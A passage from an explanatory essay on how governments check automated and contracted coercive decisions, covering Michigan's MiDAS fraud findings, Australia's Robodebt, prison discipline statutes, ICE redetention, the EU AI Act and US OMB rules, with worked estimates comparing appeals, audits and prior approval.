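FAST Enterprises, a software company, configured almost all of MiDAS and wrote the code for its logic trees, but the agency alone decided what the trees contained. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, managed the project and advised on policy. It recommended averaging wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures, and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".

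CSG was more cautious than its client about human review. It advised that MiDAS should only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency automated the decisions. The vendors' role also weakens the claim that they were the main problem. A government agency chose the rules, so theorists who object to private decision-makers would have had little to object to here, and federal courts never made a vendor pay.

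A weakness of CSG's proposal was that an examiner who disagreed with the system would have had to send the case to a manager for approval, while one who agreed could simply close it. The annotation experiment suggests that examiners would have corrected fewer of the system's errors as a result, since people correct less when it takes more work.

### What an appeal achieved for Grant Bauserman

Many people missed the 30-day limit for appeals because they didn't know about the accusation, but Grant Bauserman appealed on time. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), he collected benefits from September 2013 to March 2014 after leaving his job. In December 2014 the agency accused him of misleading it and demanded $19,910. He appealed through the agency's website, and the hearing office sent the case back to the agency. In June 2015, while his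 appeal was unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. Bauserman sued on 9 September. Three weeks later the agency accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned his money.

Teddy Broe's notices went to an online account he no longer used because he had stopped claiming. He wrote to the agency in April 2015 to explain this, but it took his tax refunds in May. It first rejected his appeal as late, then reconsidered and found in his favour in November.

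The agency argued that people like them had other remedies and could not also sue for damages. The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three. It allowed such claims unless the state constitution gives another branch the job of enforcing the right, or another branch provides a remedy that protects the right at least as well as a lawsuit would. The court found no such remedy here, although the agency had already refunded both men. Justice David Viviano, dissenting, thought that only the legislature could create a right to damages.

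The ruling treats being heard before the state takes property as valuable in itself, so a refund does not settle the matter. In practice it led to a narrower remedy, a $20 million settlement that a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people took part, and their lawyer said all of them would receive more than they had lost, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). The agency had wrongly accused about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The settlement covered only people whose money the agency had taken without hearing them. It left out those whose money was first taken before a cut-off date, who had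 only six months to claim under Michigan law.

### How many wrongful decisions appeals correct in time

Bauserman's case suggests a way to judge any system of appeals. An appeal prevents harm only if the person appeals, wins, and gets the decision before the harm is done. So the share of wrongful decisions that appeals correct in time is

*C* = *a* × *s* × *t*

where *a* is the share of wrongful decisions that people appeal, *s* is the share of those appeals that succeed, and *t* is the share of successful appeals decided before the harm is done. Suppose the state makes 1,000 wrongful decisions, with *a* = 10%, *s* = 60% and *t* = 25% (all invented). Then 100 people appeal, 60 win and 15 win in time, which makes *C* 1.5%.

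The next table changes one of the invented figures at a time.

| Change | *a* | *s* | *t* | *C* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 60% | 25% | 1.5% |
| Every wronged person who appeals wins | 10% | 100% | 25% | 2.5% |
| The penalty waits until the appeal is over | 10% | 60% | 100% | 6% |
| Every decision goes to appeal automatically | 100% | 60% | 25% | 15% |

With these figures, better appeal judges would make the least difference, although arguments about the quality of an appeal system often concentrate on them. The last row is too optimistic, because the same judges would have ten times as many wrongful decisions to correct, as well as all the rightful ones to review, so *t* would fall. In Michigan, the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

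Michigan's records allow a rough check on the formula. On review, the agency overturned 43,928 findings that nobody had appealed, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Appeals had resolved another 4,955 fraud cases from the same period. Even if wrongly accused people brought and won all of those appeals, appeals corrected only about one wrongful finding in ten. The true figure must be lower, since some appeals fail, and the share corrected before the agency took any money must be lower still. Bauserman, for example, won but would not count towards *C*.

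Custody makes *t* the hardest figure to improve. The woman in the risk-rating case got a hearing automatically and won it, so *a* and *s* were as good as they can be. But the harm began when the police locked her up, and by the hearing she had already been held for nine days. A man isolated for 48 hours would need an appeal that took minutes.

### Australia's Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 Australia's national government used the same averaging method on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme spread the annual income in people's tax records evenly across fortnights, compared the result with the income they had reported to the benefits office, and required them to explain any difference. If they couldn't, the government claimed a debt. It claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a legal basis and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of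 Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

Some people did appeal, and the tribunal rejected income averaging many times. The government continued the scheme despite these rulings and legal advice that the method was unlawful. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt but left the rule in place for everyone else. The formula for *C* counts only the people who appeal, so it omits the hundreds of thousands of debts the government could have corrected by acting on a few successful appeals.

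A court approved a first Robodebt settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. A Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, which supported claims that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In June 2026 Justice Jonathan Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reported that about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it. Most can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died and a Robodebt contributed to the death. The administrators expect to finish paying individual claims by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

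### Why one mistake made thousands of times is easier to find

Appeals worked badly in both countries, but the later reviews found errors on a scale that no prison inspector could match, because most of the errors were repeats of a single one.

Suppose an agency makes 20,000 decisions and 1,000 of them are wrong (invented figures). An auditor who reads 200 files chosen at random should find about ten wrong ones. If individual officials made the mistakes, these will be ten different mistakes by ten different people, and correcting them leaves 990 others. To find those, somebody has to read the remaining 19,800 files, which takes about 9,900 hours at half an hour each. If one rule in a program caused all the mistakes, the ten files will look alike, and the auditor can identify the rule, search the database for every case it affected, and send the whole list for correction.

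Software also makes errors easier to recognise. An auditor can give a program an invented case, change one fact and compare the results, but cannot rerun a guard's decision. The guard often writes the only record, as at Brook House, whereas a computer logs events automatically, including embarrassing ones. When Michigan officials testified that an examiner had decided Mendyk's case, Lawson noted that the log showed "batch" beside each step. The steps had taken several seconds, between eight in the evening and one in the morning.

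An agency can also correct a shared error in bulk by changing who has to prove what. When Michigan reviewed findings based on averaged wages, it reversed them unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often didn't do. Someone who had never received a letter could therefore be cleared without doing anything, so *a* in the formula no longer mattered.

This is the strongest argument for relying on after-the-fact checks of software decisions. It applies even to the risk-rating case, which looks like a one-off mix-up. If the software attaches court records by name alone, an auditor could list everyone it matched to a record that way and check their dates of birth. The audit would correct every wrong match, not just the one the woman's lawyer corrected.

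This argument holds only if someone checks the tool's decisions. MiDAS made automatic findings for almost two years, and the review finished two years after they stopped. An auditor can correct thousands of cases at once, but a bad rule applied at the same speed can harm thousands of people before the audit starts. In Australia, finding the error was not enough, because officials who knew about it could keep the scheme going.

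Many recent AI models are also harder to audit than MiDAS or Robodebt. Those systems ran on rules that a person could read, and Michigan could identify the rule that caused most of its reversals. A model trained on old cases may make more mistakes about one group of people without containing any rule that an auditor could point to. The auditor can still measure the pattern but may not be able to identify which decisions were wrong.

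Detention scores are harder to audit because no record shows what a detained person would have done if released. An auditor can check wages against an employer's records years later and can find wrongly matched names, but can't identify every needless detention. An agency could withhold the score in some cases at random, as Dane County did. It would then learn whether the tool led to more needless bail orders overall, but not which people had received one.

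## Controls that act before or during the decision

Some people are wrongly detained in ways no audit can identify, and others are held in isolation that ends before an inspector arrives. Both groups need a check before the decision takes effect or while someone can still stop it. Governments already use several such checks. The objections to them are mostly practical. They cost money, they delay decisions that may be urgent, and the officials in charge may approve whatever they are sent.

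### Powers that a company may not use

The simplest control is a list of decisions that the contractor may not make. Tennessee's list appears in FindLaw's *Tennessee Code Title 41. Correctional Institutions and Inmates § 41-24-110*. No contract may give a prison company the state commissioner's authority to:

- develop or apply the procedures for calculating release dates, parole eligibility and sentence credits (time off for good conduct or work)
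- grant, deny or revoke those credits
- approve prisoners for furlough or work release, or decide what work they do and what they earn for it
- move a prisoner to more or less restrictive custody
- take any disciplinary action.

The section was still in the state's code in 2026, as Counsel Stack's *Powers and duties not delegable to contractor* shows. It goes further than federal policy on inherently governmental functions, which reserves the decision to imprison someone but lets a company run the prison. Louisiana Legislature's *Powers and duties not delegable to contractor* (1989) has a similar list, but it omits custody levels and covers discipline only where a punishment takes away sentence credits. West Virginia Legislature's *Powers and duties not delegable to contractor* also bars companies from making recommendations to the parole authority. That ban would have been relevant in Mississippi,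 although it would not by itself keep guards' conduct reports out of the parole board's file. Reserved powers don't answer every objection, since the company's guards keep the everyday discretion over prisoners that Cordelli objects to.

Tennessee keeps the final decision on prison discipline but lets company employees sit on the boards that hear charges in company-run prisons. Several prisoners sued, arguing that this broke the statute, but the Tennessee Supreme Court disagreed in *Mandela v. Campbell* (1998). According to a later appeal ruling published by Tennessee Courts, the court reasoned that the state kept final authority as long as an official chosen by the commissioner could approve or modify the board's recommendation. Another ruling from Tennessee Courts quotes *Mandela* as saying that the board's proposed punishment "was merely a recommendation" until the state's representative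 had reviewed the case and approved it. That ruling also held that a prisoner could not bring his challenge against the company employee who chaired the board, because that person had no power to punish him, so requiring state approval at least makes the state answerable for the punishment.

This is prior approval, since no punishment takes effect until an official signs. But it has the same weakness as the FCC's approval of forecasts in *Consumers' Research*. The court looked at whether officials had the power to refuse, not how carefully they used it. In a 2014 case described by Tennessee Courts, a prisoner named Walton complained that the board had heard no physical evidence and that the officer who reported him had made contradictory statements. The warden and then the commissioner's designee upheld the decision. Walton may well have been guilty, but an official who decides from the file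 depends on a record that the company's employees compiled, and the dispute in a case like this is about whether to believe them.

To test whether officials' approval is an effective check, the state could publish how often they refuse to sign and occasionally send them an invented file with an obvious fault. An official who approves the invented file is probably approving faulty real ones too.

### How Britain handed over prison discipline

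Britain began with a stricter arrangement. Each private prison had a director appointed by the company and a controller employed by the government. In a letter to an MP printed in Hansard's *HC Deb 10 July 1996 vol 281 cc174-5W* (1996), Richard Tilt of the Prison Service explained that the controller conducted all disciplinary hearings. The director could segregate or restrain a prisoner only in an emergency.

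Parliament ended this with the *Offender Management Act 2007*, as its official notes explain. Directors may now hear charges and set punishments themselves, and may segregate or restrain prisoners routinely. The Prison Rules still bind them, and certain charges must go to an independent adjudicator. Apart from these limits, the state checks their decisions afterwards. Under the *Prisoner Discipline Procedures Adjudications Policy Framework* (2026), officials monitor private prisons' compliance with the discipline rules through ordinary contract management.

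There is a reasonable argument for the change. A controller who spends the morning hearing charges is not monitoring the contract, and is badly placed to criticise a disciplinary system that he or she runs. But contract management is the kind of check that ICE rarely used against its contractors, and the British version would have to work much better to replace an official at the hearing.

Controllers still approve some decisions in advance. Their duties in the Ministry of Justice's *HQ Job Description (JD)* include agreeing to a prisoner's release on a home curfew or on temporary licence, signing release licences, investigating custody officers and suspending the certificates that allow them to work. So the state kept prior approval of early release, which protects the public from bad decisions, but gave it up for most decisions to isolate prisoners, where it would have protected the prisoner.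 People in British immigration detention are now better protected in this respect, because a Home Office manager must approve their isolation beforehand unless it is urgent.

### Making the decision wait

A state can also let the company or agency decide but postpone the decision's effect until a public body has ruled. FINRA's rules do this automatically when a firm appeals against a fine, whereas in horse racing an appeal alone does not suspend the penalty. An automatic stay protects people better than a right to ask for one, because someone who has just lost a job or a licence does not have to persuade anybody to grant it.

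A stay on collecting money until an appeal is decided usually does little harm. If Michigan had waited for the result of Grant Bauserman's appeal, he would have kept his tax refund. If he had lost, the agency could have taken the money some months later. Some people would appeal only to gain time, and some debts would become impossible to collect, but a short deadline for the ruling would limit both problems. A stay doesn't help people who never appeal, and in Michigan they were the large majority.

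In a prison, a stay can delay punishments but not emergency measures. Isolating a prisoner for insulting a guard can wait a day for a ruling, but isolating one to stop a fight can't. If only punishments had to wait, the company running the prison would have a reason to label them safety measures, so someone would also have to check the labels.

Some decisions can wait because the state chooses when to make them. US immigration authorities let many people live at home during their court cases and require them to report for check-ins. The Department of Homeland Security used to have a rule against detaining these people again unless it first found that their circumstances had changed. In May 2025 it began re-arresting large numbers of them without such a finding. ICE detained Chancely Fanfan, a Haitian minister, at a routine check-in that year. He missed his baby's first birthday before ICE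 released him in December.

In 2026 a federal judge in San Diego, Dana Sabraw, temporarily stopped ICE from routinely redetaining people at check-ins in two California counties, according to KPBS's *San Diego judge temporarily blocks ICE from redetaining people at check-ins*. ICE must now decide for each person whether a significant change in circumstances has made them a flight risk or a danger. Sabraw also certified the case as a class action, so the order protects people who have never spoken to a lawyer. Previously, each detained person had to file a habeas petition, which asks a court to order someone's release. One immigration lawyer told KPBS that he had never needed to file one in 26 years of practice before the current administration.

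The order should cause little delay, since ICE chooses the date of the appointment and could make its finding the week before. The department also worked this way for years. The order's weakness is that ICE itself makes the finding. The plaintiffs had complained in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* (2026) that ICE held no hearing before detaining people again. A hearing before someone outside ICE would be a stronger check than a form that ICE fills in. After a court order in 2020, ICE's New York office added worksheets, assigned nobody to review them, and went on deciding as before. The San Diego order is also temporary and covers only people ICE had already released once.

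Release by default deals with officials who don't answer. The company may act at once, but the measure ends at a fixed time unless an official confirms it, as with the 24-hour limit on isolation in British removal centres. Under an ordinary review, the measure continues if nobody replies. ICE's field offices ignored their inspectors' lists of faults more often than not, and the faults remained. The offices would have had a reason to reply if their silence had ended the practices the inspectors criticised.

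A missed telephone call could put a violent man back on the wing. A rule could reduce that risk by passing an unanswered request to a second official before the time limit expires. It would also have to count hours across separate isolations, or a company could release a man for ten minutes and restart the time limit. Good evidence on how often officials let such measures lapse is hard to find, but it would show whether they are reading the requests.

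### What the EU requires before police search for a face

The EU AI Act uses the same idea for live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watch list. The Act bans police from using it in public places, with three exceptions that Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes as narrow. They cover searches for missing people and victims of certain crimes, threats to life or threats of terrorism, and searches for suspects in listed serious crimes. Under *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*, police need prior authorisation for each of these uses from a judge or an independent authority whose decision binds them. In an urgent case they may start without it, but they must request it within 24 hours and stop at once if it is refused.

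Police must apply for authorisation within 24 hours, but the judge may rule later. Suppose they run the cameras outside a stadium for four hours one evening, citing urgency, and apply the next morning. The judge can then order them to delete the data but can no longer prevent any of the stops they made. For an operation that short, the urgent procedure is after-the-fact supervision. The authorisation also covers the operation as a whole, so the judge does not review each stop in advance, such as when an officer stops a man because he resembles somebody on the list.

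A different rule in the Act is better suited to protecting him. Under Article 14, as published by the European Commission, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric system until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national law may exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it treats the requirement as disproportionate. A false match is most likely to lead to a coercive decision in those fields.

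Most of these rules have not started to apply. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law passed in July 2026, sets the current dates:

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Ban on live facial recognition by police, with authorisation for the exceptions | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| Authorisation for searching recorded footage for a suspect or convicted person | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
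| Two people to confirm a biometric match | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of other listed high-risk tools, including many that police use | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | Required by 2 August 2030 |

The rule on recorded footage is looser than the one on live cameras. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, police may request authorisation up to 48 hours after starting a search, and an administrative authority may grant it if its decision is binding and a court can review it. Police need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time from objective facts linked to the crime. So police who film a crowd and search the recording later may face a lighter check than police who search it live, although the result for a wrongly matched person is much the same. Verfassungsblog's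 *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) stresses this distinction between live and later searches. Article 26 forbids police to take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a search of recorded footage, but, as *Loomis* showed, it is easy to add a second reason.

### What US agencies must do before using a tool

The main US federal rules are still those in memorandum M-25-21. The White House (2025) announced it that April, along with a companion memorandum on procurement, as a way to remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". The personnel office was still applying it in August 2026, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), and nothing appears to have replaced it since. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025)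 covers the terms on which agencies buy language models.

M-25-21 puts its strongest checks before a tool's first use. OMB requires an agency to test a high-impact tool in advance and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the tool must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. If the vendor keeps its code secret, the agency can send the tool test cases and study the answers. After launch, the agency must monitor the tool, train the people who use it and provide human oversight. People affected must have a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The memorandum does not require an official to approve each result before the agency acts on it.

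Advance testing would be well suited to catching the mistake in the risk-rating case. A tester could enter two invented women with the same name, give one of them four missed court dates, and see which of them the software rates as high risk. The test might take an afternoon and would protect everyone the tool later scored from that mistake. But it would not show how officials respond to a rating, which depends as much on their workload and habits as on the software.

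The memorandum also has gaps. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any safeguard for a particular tool if that safeguard would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Small pilot programmes and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

The definition of AI leaves a less obvious gap because it excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. ICE's Risk Classification Assessment, which adds up points from a fixed table, probably falls outside it, as would a federal system built like MiDAS. Yet the Risk Classification Assessment and MiDAS did more documented harm than most tools the definition covers, and the harm came from how agencies used the output.

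MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that, under the personnel office's guidance, a tool counts as high-impact if officials approve its output without examining the underlying record. This rule gives agencies a reason to take review seriously, but also a reason to claim that their officials examine the record.

### How many wrongful hours each control prevents

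The isolation case allows a rough comparison of these controls, using invented figures throughout. Suppose a company isolates 100 detainees a month, 20 of them wrongly, and each isolation lasts 48 hours unless an official ends it. With no check, those 20 men wrongly spend a total of 20 × 48 = 960 hours in isolation.

An official who looks at each case *r* hours after it starts, and recognises a share *q* of the wrongful ones, leaves

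*H* = 20 × [(1 − *q*) × 48 + *q* × *r*]

wrongful hours. The first term covers the men whose cases the official gets wrong, who serve the full 48 hours. The second covers the men whom the official releases. For prior approval, *r* is 0.

A monthly inspection usually comes too late. A two-day isolation has about a 1 in 15 chance of being in progress when the inspector visits, and on average half of it is left. The inspector can therefore help only 1.3 of the 20 men on average, and saves each of those helped about 24 hours of isolation.

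| Control | Wrongful hours if officials recognise 75% of bad cases | Wrongful hours if they recognise 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 960 | 960 |
| Monthly inspection | 936 | 957 |
| Review at four hours | 300 | 872 |
| Prior approval | 240 | 864 |

If officials are careful, replacing a monthly inspection with a review at four hours prevents 636 hours of wrongful isolation, and requiring prior approval instead prevents only another 60. If they are careless, the choice of control hardly matters. An official who approves isolations by telephone without asking questions prevents fewer wrongful hours than one who visits four hours into an isolation and examines it properly.

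The table probably overstates the benefit of prior approval, because it assumes that officials judge equally well at both times. Before an isolation starts, the official usually has only the guard's account. Four hours later, the official can watch the corridor footage and talk to the detainee. With these figures, a careful review at four hours leaves fewer wrongful hours than prior approval if approval catches less than about 69% of wrongful isolations. Using both leaves even fewer. If approval stops 60% of the wrongful isolations and the later review catches 75% of the rest, 120 wrongful hours remain.

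The calculation also leaves out deterrence. If guards worry about the monthly inspection, they may start fewer wrongful isolations. To match the 300 hours, though, deterrence would have to cut wrongful isolations from 20 to between six and seven. The warning at D. Ray James suggests that a company can change that much when it fears losing the contract, but ICE's record suggests that inspections alone rarely create that fear.

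The table also leaves out the delay that prior approval causes. If each approval takes 15 minutes, the 80 detainees who do need isolating wait 20 hours in total, and staff have to keep them away from the others in some other way until then. Both controls also need officials outside office hours, as in the isolation case, which happened on a Friday evening. A hundred reviews a month at an hour each is less than one full-time job, but keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time staff, before holidays and sickness. One team could cover several centres by video, though its members would see less than they would in person.

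### Decisions that cannot wait

Prior approval is impossible when the danger develops faster than an official can answer the telephone. That is true of fewer decisions than it might seem:

| Decision | Can it wait for an official? | How quickly the harm is done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pulling apart two people who are fighting | No | In seconds or minutes |
| Isolating one of them straight afterwards | Usually not | Over hours and days |
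| Keeping him isolated once everyone is calm | Yes | Over hours and days |
| Strip-searching a new arrival who gives no sign of hiding anything | Yes | In minutes |
| Detaining an arrested person because of a risk score | Usually, for an hour or two | Over days |

Force used in a fight (the first row) is the difficult case, because no official can approve it beforehand and no review can undo it. The state has to act before the fight starts, by limiting what guards can do and deciding who will be there. A strip search is over just as quickly, but it can wait, so it is much better suited to prior approval than its length suggests.

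Limits on equipment are probably the most dependable rules, since they do not rely on anyone's judgement at the time. A guard who does not carry CS gas cannot misuse it, so ICE's waiver allowing one facility to use the gas removed a real protection. Limits on conduct, such as a ban on holding anyone by the neck, are weaker because a guard can break them in a moment. When this happened at Brook House, the staff did not record the incident.

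A rule on conduct needs somebody present who will enforce it. A second officer can step in, but may prefer not to if both work for the same company. This is an argument for the French requirement that police officers supervise private guards as they work. The next best control is Britain's power to suspend a custody officer's certificate, which could protect others after the first victim has been harmed.

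Staffing levels also change what guards choose to do. A company can save staff time by isolating someone instead of calming an argument down, but most of that saving disappears if the contract sets a minimum number of guards for every shift and the government enforces it, because the company pays them either way. Experience probably matters too, since Mukherjee suggests that new guards write more reports because they haven't learned other ways to keep order. But extra guards are expensive, and many governments hire companies to save money. One additional post, filled day and night by guards on the $50,000 a year that Mississippi paid its public ones, costs over $200,000 a year. There is also little evidence that such requirements reduce force in private custody, so a government that adopted them would have to measure the results.

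OMB accepts that human approval is impractical for an automated safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. Very few coercive decisions are that urgent. MiDAS made its fraud findings within seconds in the middle of the night, but waiting for an investigator in the morning would have done no harm. The official in the risk-rating case was short of time because one person had to read twenty files. Before signing the order, the official could have asked the woman, who was already in the building, whether the four missed court dates were hers.
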